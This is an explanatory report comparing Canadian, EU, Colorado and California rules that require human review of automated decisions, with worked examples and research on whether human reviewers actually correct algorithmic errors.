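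The guide covers simple rules as well as AI, including software that only summarises a file for an officer. Immigration officers have used one such tool, Chinook, since 2018 to see condensed versions of visa files. Lawyers complained that officers relied on the summaries and issued generic refusals. According to Das and colleagues, the immigration department answers that Chinook is built on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Under the guide, those points would not exempt Chinook from the directive, though it might be exempt because of its age.

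Software that only automates a calculation, or applies a plain legal criterion such as a minimum age, is also exempt. This is reasonable, because checking that an applicant is 18 doesn't require an expert panel. But Robodebt's central step was also a calculation. A department with a similar scheme could describe income averaging as arithmetic, although it rests on a bad judgement about how people earn money. The guide treats matching data for an officer and estimating the probability of fraud as within the directive's scope, so the scheme should be covered too. However, the department itself makes the initial decision about whether its system is covered, so it may never have to defend its description to anyone.

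Finally, a department can request an exception to a requirement it can't meet. It explains why it can't meet the requirement, and two of its own senior officials approve the request before it goes to a government-wide architecture board. The guide doesn't tell departments to publish these requests, so outsiders may never learn that a system received an exception, although they can read the scores of systems that went through the questionnaire.

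### Article 22: decisions based "solely" on software

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies and public bodies since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Courts and regulators treat the article as a ban, so it applies even if the person never objects.

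The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the affected person has a right to human intervention, to give her side and to contest the decision. Human review, otherwise mandatory, is therefore required only if she asks for it, much as in Colorado and California. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article does not explicitly require them to include human review.

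The ban covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an organisation can also avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Regulators have long held that a token reviewer does not count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Guidance from the Dutch regulator in July 2025 also requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The supervisor for the EU's own institutions, EDPS (2026), wants more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

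The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a borderline case in which an AI tool scores 500 CVs overnight and gives a hiring manager a shortlist of ten. The manager glances at the list and invites all ten to interview. It is debatable whether he decided to invite those ten, but it is much harder to argue that he decided to reject the other 490, whose CVs he never opened. The software's ranking alone determined those rejections.

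### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret.

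SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The lender could point to an employee who had handled the application, and it could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. On that view, neither company had made a decision based solely on automated processing, so the woman had no rights under Article 22 against either of them.

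The court rejected this and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. They left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

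The judgment makes nominal human review much less useful for avoiding the rules on automated decisions. A lender used to be able to avoid them by having a clerk handle the score before the decision letter went out. Now, the more closely the clerk follows the score, the stronger the argument that the score itself was the decision.

The court did not specify how much reliance counts as strong. A regulator can't tell whether clerks rely strongly on the score from the share of low-scoring applicants they refuse, just as a low override rate can't prove that review is nominal. The regulator would also need to know what else the clerks looked at and how long they took.

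The duty also falls on the company that calculates the score. An employee there might correct a mistaken debt record or recalculate the score, but cannot grant the loan. An applicant who obtains human intervention from the credit agency may still have to persuade the lender to reopen the application.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package (described by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

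The EU's member states also seem to have been unpersuaded. In February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) set out changes to the Commission's proposal. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU (2026) was still revising the package in late May. The existing article applies unless the Council and the European Parliament both adopt an amendment.

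The United Kingdom has already gone further. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions by default if people can learn of them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use especially sensitive data face tighter limits, and a minister can define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

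### Article 14 of the AI Act: the ability to intervene

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, border control and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Under Article 14, the company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

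The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* presents these requirements as an advance on the GDPR, which calls for meaningful human involvement but doesn't describe the person who provides it.

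Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone be able to intervene, not that someone review each case. An office could have one trained employee monitor a benefits system on a dashboard, with the power to reverse any refusal, and still send thousands of refusals that no one has read. The GDPR might forbid that, but Article 14 alone probably would not.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

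How much the second person adds depends on whether the two check "separately". Suppose the software returns 100 false matches and each checker recognises 60% of them as false. One checker working alone would let 40 through. Two working independently would let through only the 16 that both get wrong (40% of 40%). If the second checker always copies the first, all 40 get through, and the paperwork still shows two confirmations. Requiring two confirmations also means that more genuine matches are rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of them, two independent checkers will together reject nearly 10%.

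The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Public authorities are most likely to use such systems in these fields, where a false match can lead to an arrest. A border post with only one officer on duty at night may need some flexibility, but a legislature could provide it by allowing a colleague elsewhere to check the image on a screen. The Act's recitals accept that the two people may come from different organisations.

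This exception is much easier to see than the Pentagon's waiver. It needs a basis in law, which the public can read, so an official can't grant it for a single case. For systems that remain under the rule, the Act requires logs that identify the people who verified each match, so an inspector could count confirmations and see whether the same two colleagues always agree within seconds.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt until their makers change the design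 significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by a later deadline.

A company can also argue that its system isn't high-risk. The Act exempts software on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people can't be exempted. The company itself judges whether the exemption applies and must document its assessment, much as a Canadian department scores its own software.

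### Article 20 of the Digital Services Act: a person on appeal

The Digital Services Act puts the human step after the decision. Online platforms may let software remove a post or suspend an account without human review. They must tell the user why and whether they used automated means, and let the user complain for free through their complaint system for at least six months. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

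Under Article 20, platforms must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. A user can then take the dispute to a court or to an independent body outside the platform, whose decision does not bind either side.

By early 2026, according to the European Commission, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms had reversed around 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

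These figures have the same limits as the insurers' appeal rates, but nearly 50 million reversals are good evidence that the complaint step changes outcomes. If a post is restored after three weeks, the user may have lost little, or may have lost the whole audience for an event that has already happened.

It is less clear how much of this work people did. Spending one minute of staff time on each of 165 million complaints would take 2.75 million hours, or nearly 1,400 full-time years. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to let software propose answers and have staff approve them in bulk. "Supervision" could mean that a person reads the complaint, but a platform might claim that it also covers a person overseeing a queue that software clears. The platform has to give the user a reasoned answer, but Article 20 doesn't require it to state how long anyone spent on the case.

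Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules. After a warning, a platform can also temporarily stop processing complaints from someone who often files manifestly unfounded ones. That is a reasonable defence against abuse, provided that software doesn't decide which complaints are unfounded.

### Where each text leaves a way round

| Rule | Way round the human step | Who can take it | What an outsider could find |
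|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | A score below Level III | The department | The published assessment |
| Canadian directive | An exception | The department, through the review board | Perhaps nothing |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Contract, consent or authorising law, if nobody then asks for a person | The organisation or a legislature | A privacy notice or a statute |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A reviewer who follows the software | The organisation | Little without logs of the reviewer's work |
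| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight of the system without review of each case | The organisation that uses it | The oversight arrangements, if a regulator asks |
| AI Act, two-person rule | A law that calls the rule disproportionate | A legislature | The law |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | No complaint, or bulk approval of software's answers | The user or the platform | Totals of complaints and reversals |

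The Canadian and European rules treat the van driver from the benefits-office example differently. Suppose the software gives her a score of 0.08 and refuses her application before anyone opens the file. In a Canadian federal department, the directive would allow this if the system were at Level I or II. Whether a person had to take part would depend on a questionnaire that officials completed before she applied, not on her own circumstances.

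In the EU, the refusal would fall under Article 22, because losing a housing benefit is a significant effect. The office has no contract with her, and consent would be doubtful when she needs the money, so it would have to rely on a law that authorises automated refusals. If no such law existed, the office could not lawfully refuse her without meaningful human involvement. If the AI Act's high-risk duties applied to the office's system, the office would also need trained staff who could reverse the refusal from December 2027, though they might never look at her file.

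Suppose the office has a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. In Canada, the click might satisfy the older wording for Level III but would breach the draft's requirement to check for accuracy. In the EU, the click should not count as human involvement. To prove the breach in either place, the applicant would have to show what the clerk did in the seconds before clicking, and the office holds that evidence.

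## Colorado and California: human review on request, and its exceptions

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado business that uses software to refuse someone a loan, a job or a flat will have to offer a human review if the person asks, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". California is introducing two sets of rules. Its privacy regulations let people opt out of automated decisions unless the business offers a human appeal. An employment law, SB 947, requires a person to check some decisions to discipline or dismiss employees.

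All three give businesses more freedom than California's requirement that a clinician make every medical denial or the EU's Article 22 ban on most solely automated decisions.

| Law | Applies from | Decisions covered | When a person must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits | After a bad outcome, if the affected person asks and review is commercially reasonable |
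| California's privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Financial services, housing, education, work and health care | When someone opts out, or when someone appeals if the business offers appeals instead |
| California's SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | Whenever the employer relies primarily on software |

### When software "materially influences" a decision in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. The older law would have required annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The new law drops both requirements and focuses on a business's duties to each person it turns down.

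It applies when software "materially influences" a decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Clerical uses don't count, and neither do tools that only summarise or organise information for a person. A lender is not exempt just because a loan officer makes the final decision, since a score can influence the officer.

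In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible tests for whether a factor's influence is more than trivial. Under the first, a factor is trivial only if its impact is trifling or incidental. Under the second, it can be trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. Suppose a loan officer gives the software's score a weight of 20% and her own reading of the file 80%, and the score tips a borderline applicant into refusal. The first test would cover that refusal, but the second might not.

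Both tests presume that the score influenced the officer's decision if she saw the score and her decision matched it. Under the first, the lender could rebut this by showing that she recorded her own judgement before seeing the score. Recording it first would also protect her from automation bias. Under the second, the lender could show that a qualified officer analysed substantial other information that supported the refusal. This is weaker evidence of independence, since most loan files contain something that supports a refusal.

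The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, preferred the second test. In its submission to the department, *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber argued that an officer can agree with a score without having relied on it. That is true, but the lender is much better placed than the applicant to prove it. The department's October draft still contained a presumption, and the Chamber again asked the department to narrow it.

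The law exempts some organisations regardless of what their software does. Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health-privacy law are mostly exempt, and insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying. Covered decisions include public benefits, but according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the attorney general's office has stated that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The van driver's benefits office would therefore not have to give her a review under this law.

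### What counts as a meaningful review

Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the business must describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. It must also explain how to get more information, correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

The Act defines *meaningful human review* more fully than most laws. Reviewers must be trained for the job and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider any relevant primary evidence available, such as payslips, and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the software's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output.

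A reviewer who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, would fail this test because they could not have considered any evidence. It is harder to tell whether a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file is defaulting to the software, because a low override rate is not enough to determine this.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would make this easier to check by requiring a record of who reviewed the case, when, with what evidence and for what reasons. "Whenever feasible", the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Management may not steer the reviewer, and the reviewer may not use decision-making software to help with the review.

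Under the same draft, a business would have 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review and reply. Because the first notice can come up to 30 days after the decision, a person who requests a review the day it arrives could wait 75 days from the decision for a reply. The draft would require the business to suspend the decision during the review "where possible". That could keep a tenant in her flat, but it would do little for someone who needs a loan before the review ends.

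The department revised the draft in October and adopted final rules on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

The Act doesn't define this phrase, so the adopted rules list factors to consider, including the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of a review, and the availability of qualified staff. A business that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence.

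These factors resemble the routing rule, in which a review is worth doing if it is expected to reduce losses by more than it costs. Suppose a review takes 45 minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time, so it costs $45, and 10% of reviews correct a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal costs the borrower $600 in extra interest elsewhere, a review is worth $60 on average, and the lender should do it. If the refusal is for a store card worth $50 to the customer, a review is worth only $5, which is less than it costs.

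The rules include harm to the borrower, although the word "commercially" might suggest that only the lender's losses matter. A lender that made $100 on each loan therefore couldn't value the first review at $10 and decline it on that basis. The rules don't specify how much weight the harm to the borrower should have.

The August draft went further by presuming that a review was reasonable where a decision was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", with housing as its example. A business could rebut this presumption by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. The last ground is troubling because somebody has to look at the case to know that a review could not change the outcome, and a landlord who is confident in the software will be inclined to think that no review could.

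Outsiders will find it hard to learn how often businesses use this exception. Each January from 2028, the attorney general must report the number of enforcement actions and the number of periods granted to correct violations. Neither figure shows how many people asked for a review or how many businesses declined.

### A right that only the attorney general can enforce

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, so someone wrongly denied a review can't sue under it, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply. For the 2026–27 fiscal year the legislature gave the office $46,190, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The Act is in force for only half of that year, but even one full-time investigator could not check many of the state's lenders, landlords and employers.

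If a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must notify the business and allow 60 days for correction before taking action. A lender that had ignored a request for review could presumably correct the violation by carrying out the review. It would therefore lose almost nothing by refusing the request and waiting for a notice, except that the attorney general can skip the notice if a violation was knowing or repeated. The duty to allow time for correction ends in 2030.

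The attorney general's office has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this promise does not bind the office or define those words. The Chamber wanted at least a year between publication of the final rules and the first duties under them taking effect.

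A federal court order may give businesses some of that time. The AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 law, and the U.S. Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the court entered the order on 27 April with the parties' agreement. The order bars the attorney general from investigating or acting on violations of either the old law or the new one that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

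The company has until 17 December, 28 days from the adoption of the rules, to make that request. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that it might not file at all. If it does and the court rules in May, a lender that ignored every request for review in February would have broken a law that was in force, but on Legal 500's description the attorney general could never act on that violation.

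### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Taft's *Reminder* (2026) sets out when a decision has enough human involvement to fall outside the regulations. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision.

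If a loan officer meets all three conditions, these California rules don't apply to the software, even if she follows its score. The applicant then has no right to opt out or to an explanation of how the software works. In Colorado, the same applicant could still ask for a second person to review the decision if the score had materially influenced it. California's approach gives lenders a good reason to involve a competent person from the start, but also a reason to overstate an incompetent one's abilities.

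When software replaces the decision-maker, a business must tell people in advance and let them opt out. Taft notes that the business then needs another way to decide the cases of those who do. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person with the authority to change the decision. Narrower exceptions also cover some decisions about hiring and work.

Whether a lender offers an opt-out or an appeal affects who gets a human review. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and the software would refuse 3,000 of them. If 10% of all applicants opt out, people decide 1,000 cases, including about 300 that the software would have refused. If the lender offers appeals instead and 5% of those refused appeal, people review only 150 cases, all after the refusal. In this example, appeals spare reviewers the cases that the software would have approved, but reach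 half as many of the applicants it would have refused.

### SB 947: relying "solely" or "primarily" on software

The California employment law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

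The corroboration has to happen even if the employee never asks for it, unlike a review in Colorado. But a guide for employers in the National Law Review (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer might argue that a productivity score made up 45% of its reasons and a supervisor's opinion 55%. If a court accepted that, nobody would have to check the score, even though the employee would have kept her job without it.

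The reviewer may also check the output against the same data that the system used. This can catch errors in the software's calculation but not errors in the data. The Michigan staff who applied the same rules as MiDAS showed that such a reviewer may add little.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One would have required an "independent investigation" even if software had only assisted a decision, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages, replaced "worker" with "employee", and dropped "deactivation", the term for closing a gig worker's account. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, and the new one responded to his objections, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

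### A dismissed warehouse worker

In August 2027, a warehouse in California dismisses a worker after software gives her a low productivity score. Her scanner had a faulty battery, so its log counts 40 minutes of work in every shift as idle time.

SB 947 doesn't apply if her union has expressly waived it in an agreement that sets pay and conditions and protects members from "algorithmic management". She may be better off with such an agreement, because a union could negotiate better terms than the law provides. Without a waiver, whether the employer must corroborate the score depends on how far it relied on it. If the employer decides that its main reason was her supervisor's opinion, it need not corroborate the score.

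The employer must give the employee a written notice only if it relied primarily on software. If the employer decides that it didn't, the employee gets no notice and may never learn that there was a score. The law puts the burden of proof on the employer once someone shows that it used an automated system, but the employee or an investigator first has to find out that it did.

Suppose the employer accepts that it relied primarily on the score. A manager opens the scanner log, sees 40 idle minutes a shift and confirms the dismissal. The law allows the manager to use that data, so the employer can lawfully tell the worker that a person reviewed and corroborated the decision. If the manager had asked someone who worked beside the dismissed worker, she would probably have heard about the battery, and the employer could not then have used the score.

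California's privacy regulations might give the worker another chance. If the software substantially replaced the manager's judgement, she could have opted out beforehand or could now appeal, depending on which the employer offers. But if it offers appeals and she doesn't make one, no one reviews the decision further.

In Colorado, the worker would receive a notice and the right to request a review if the score had only materially influenced her dismissal. The reviewer would have to consider available relevant evidence, and under the August draft she could submit her own, such as a repair request for the scanner. Her employer could refuse the review if it had specific evidence that one was not commercially reasonable. A warehouse with hundreds of staff would find that difficult to show, but a shop with four employees and no second manager might be able to.

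### A refused borrower

In February 2027, a man in Colorado applies for an $8,000 loan to replace his car, and a lender's software refuses him. He missed three payments two years ago while he was in hospital and has paid on time since.

The lender can include the required information in the notice that federal credit law already makes it send. If the software had counted someone else's debt, the applicant could have the error corrected and, under the August draft, have the lender run the decision again. But his record is accurate, and the Act gives him no right to correct a prediction or a score, so his best option is to ask for a human review.

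The kind of review the borrower gets may depend on what he writes in his request. In an example from the August draft, a customer is refused a store's credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. If the borrower only asks the lender to look again, he might get the same kind of review. If he explains the hospital stay and attaches the discharge letter, he has a stronger claim to a fuller review, because under the draft a reviewer is expected to consider new evidence when the software lacked important information or the circumstances were unusual.

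The store-card example is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines meaningful review as including any available, relevant primary evidence. Checking whether the software works is useful, but it is not a review of the customer's case.

The lender could decline the review by claiming it is commercially unreasonable. That would be a weak argument from a large lender about an $8,000 loan, but the borrower can't sue under this law, and the federal order may prevent the attorney general from acting.

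He might have fewer rights in California. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers kinds of data that California's automated-decision rules exempt. The exempt data includes personal information that lenders handle under the federal financial-privacy law, and such information makes up much of a loan file.

### Are the exceptions justified?

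Businesses' first objection is the volume of reviews. The Chamber warned that forbidding software assistance during reviews could make them extremely costly and slow for companies with thousands of refusals. The Act requires review only on request, however. A lender that refuses 200,000 people a year and spends 45 minutes on each review would need 150,000 hours to review every case, but only 3,000 hours, or about one and a half full-time employees, if 2% of those refused asked for review. Limiting review to people who ask removes most of the burden before the lender has to argue about what is commercially reasonable.

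The exception is easier to defend for small firms. A company with three staff may have nobody who is trained, independent of the original decision and free to handle an appeal. If the law required a review, the firm might stop using the software and make the same decisions less carefully by hand. The Chamber also objected that the August draft allowed no extension of the 45 days, even when the reviewer has to audit the whole system, and that suspending a time-sensitive decision could be very disruptive.

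It was right about one clause in the draft, which treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. A reviewer who reads everything and agrees with the software has also done her job. Under that clause, a nervous lender might reverse some correct refusals to look conscientious.

Lenders have another reason to be cautious: federal law forbids discrimination in credit, and they try to treat similar applicants alike. Reviews on request can lead to unequal results even if every reviewer is fair. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups with identical records. If 5% of the first group and 2% of the second ask for a review, and reviewers reverse 20% of the refusals they see, ten people in the first group get loans and four in the second. At the October hearing, banking and technology groups also complained of possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's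 *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

A lender can deal with the inconsistency while still offering reviews. If a reviewer concludes that missed payments during a hospital stay should count for less, the lender can change the rule and reassess the other applications it refused, which would also help people who never requested a review.

Critics of SB 947 are more concerned about weak enforcement than about the exceptions. California's labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and employees may be able to sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf. But an article in the National Law Review (2026) points out that employees can't recover lost wages under the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer skipped the corroboration of 100 dismissals, each of which would have taken two hours at $60 an hour, the employer would save $12,000.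 If the state discovered five of those violations, the employer would pay $2,500 in penalties. If someone brings a case, courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which might change that calculation for a large employer.

The same article describes a federal bill that would let workers sue for their actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, though the bill is unlikely to pass. Penalties that large would make employers take corroboration seriously. They would also lead some employers to avoid useful software, or to keep workers who perform poorly because dismissing them would be risky.

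Taft raises a more basic doubt about all these rules by asking whether people will keep making better decisions than machines as the technology improves.

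## Experiments and field studies: do reviewers correct AI errors?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concluded that people can't do the job that oversight policies give them, and that promising a human reviewer helps bad systems win acceptance. Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government software. Most laws on human review assume that a person who looks at a case will correct the software's mistakes, and he compared that assumption with the research.

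### Green's case against relying on reviewers

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Stress that people keep their discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People often override the software in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The documents don't define it, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

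Colorado's later definition of meaningful review addresses part of the complaint about vagueness. Green's larger objection is that even a well-defined review may not work. He cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more, including when it was wrong. Police in London who checked live facial-recognition matches judged three times as many correct as actually were. American judges often err the other way, detaining defendants whom a risk tool recommends releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

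Reviewers struggle to correct AI errors partly because the task itself is hard. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green bases his charge that oversight rules legitimise bad systems partly on a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of rearrest, when sentencing. It had doubts about the tool's errors and biases but trusted judges to allow for them. It upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no reason to use the score unless it can change sentences, and in that case the safeguard depends entirely on judges noticing when the score is wrong.

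Reviewers can also be blamed for an AI system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system faulted the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes that before using a system, an agency publish a report justifying it by showing that the software suits the decision, that it works, and that staff can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police.

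This would make human approval mandatory for the system as a whole, as the Pentagon's senior review does for weapons. Such approval can also be nominal. An Australian Cabinet committee approved Robodebt based on a proposal that left out income averaging. Publishing the plan, as Green requires, might have let welfare lawyers spot the omission.

### What defenders of human review reply

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily but think good design can make it work. They separate three goals. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the software fails or reaches its limits. *Error detection* means spotting a bad output and deciding whether to override it. *Synergy*, the most demanding goal, means the person and the software together do better than either alone. Green's evidence is mostly about error detection and synergy. Staff who are poor at checking the software's scores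 are still needed for handover, for example to decide claims when a benefits office's software crashes.

Dividing oversight among several people, as they recommend, also helps. A developer who watches the system's results over many cases could find a repeated error that every reviewer missed.

A second group of defenders would test human reviewers and keep only the oversight arrangements that pass. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) argued that nobody should rely on human oversight that fails such tests or makes outcomes worse. This is close to the first stage of Green's plan, and Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question.

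*Better together*, a legal study of the AI Act, notes that scholars often defend oversight on another ground, that it protects human autonomy. This defence doesn't depend on accuracy, since someone might reasonably want a person to decide her claim even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. A nominal review would not meet this aim either, because the reviewer doesn't actually decide the claim.

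On accuracy alone, there is a simple test of whether imperfect reviewers are better than none. Let e be the share of cases in their queue that the software gets wrong, c their catch rate, and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors when

c·e > f·(1 − e)

Suppose the software is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers catch 20% of those errors. They do more harm than good once they overturn about 0.8% of its correct decisions. If the office sends them only a selected queue in which 20% of cases are wrong, they can overturn up to 5% before they do net harm. Weak reviewers are therefore much more useful on well-chosen cases than on everything. The formula also helps to explain why, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports, people and AI working together rarely do better than the AI alone. (It counts all errors equally, so an office that considers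 a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment would need to weight them.)

### Allegheny County: when the screen showed the wrong score

Staff at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, which now estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from the home within two years.

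The tool also sets defaults (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the number and preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is seven or older, it preselects closing the report. A supervisor can override either default.

In the tool's early years, the county misleadingly called the top-scoring reports "mandatory" screen-ins. Staff followed the default in only 61% of those cases between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

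If staff open an unnecessary investigation, the family suffers an intrusion, but an investigator who never sees the score then looks at the facts. If staff wrongly close a report, there may be no further review until someone else calls.

For a time, some of the tool's scores were wrong because a technical fault made database queries return zeros for facts that were in the records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the incorrect ones. They analysed 11,802 referrals, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

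Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated the highest-risk referrals about equally often regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations support their judgement. Among the families they visited in the 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

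The evidence that staff corrected errors is weaker for scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66% of all the referrals that the screen flagged as mandatory and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they were only somewhat more likely to reject a mistaken flag than flags overall. Below the top band, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test what helped the staff, but their main explanation is persuasive. Staff had heard the caller's account and could open the original records, which still contained the facts the tool had read as zeros. They had also done the job before the tool existed. People hired later would lack that experience and might depend on the score more.

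The score errors came from a fault rather than a designed experiment, and most were small. No reviewer could be expected to notice a score of 18 that should have been 17. The recalculated scores may also reflect a few facts that the county recorded after the call, although the researchers think this mattered little.

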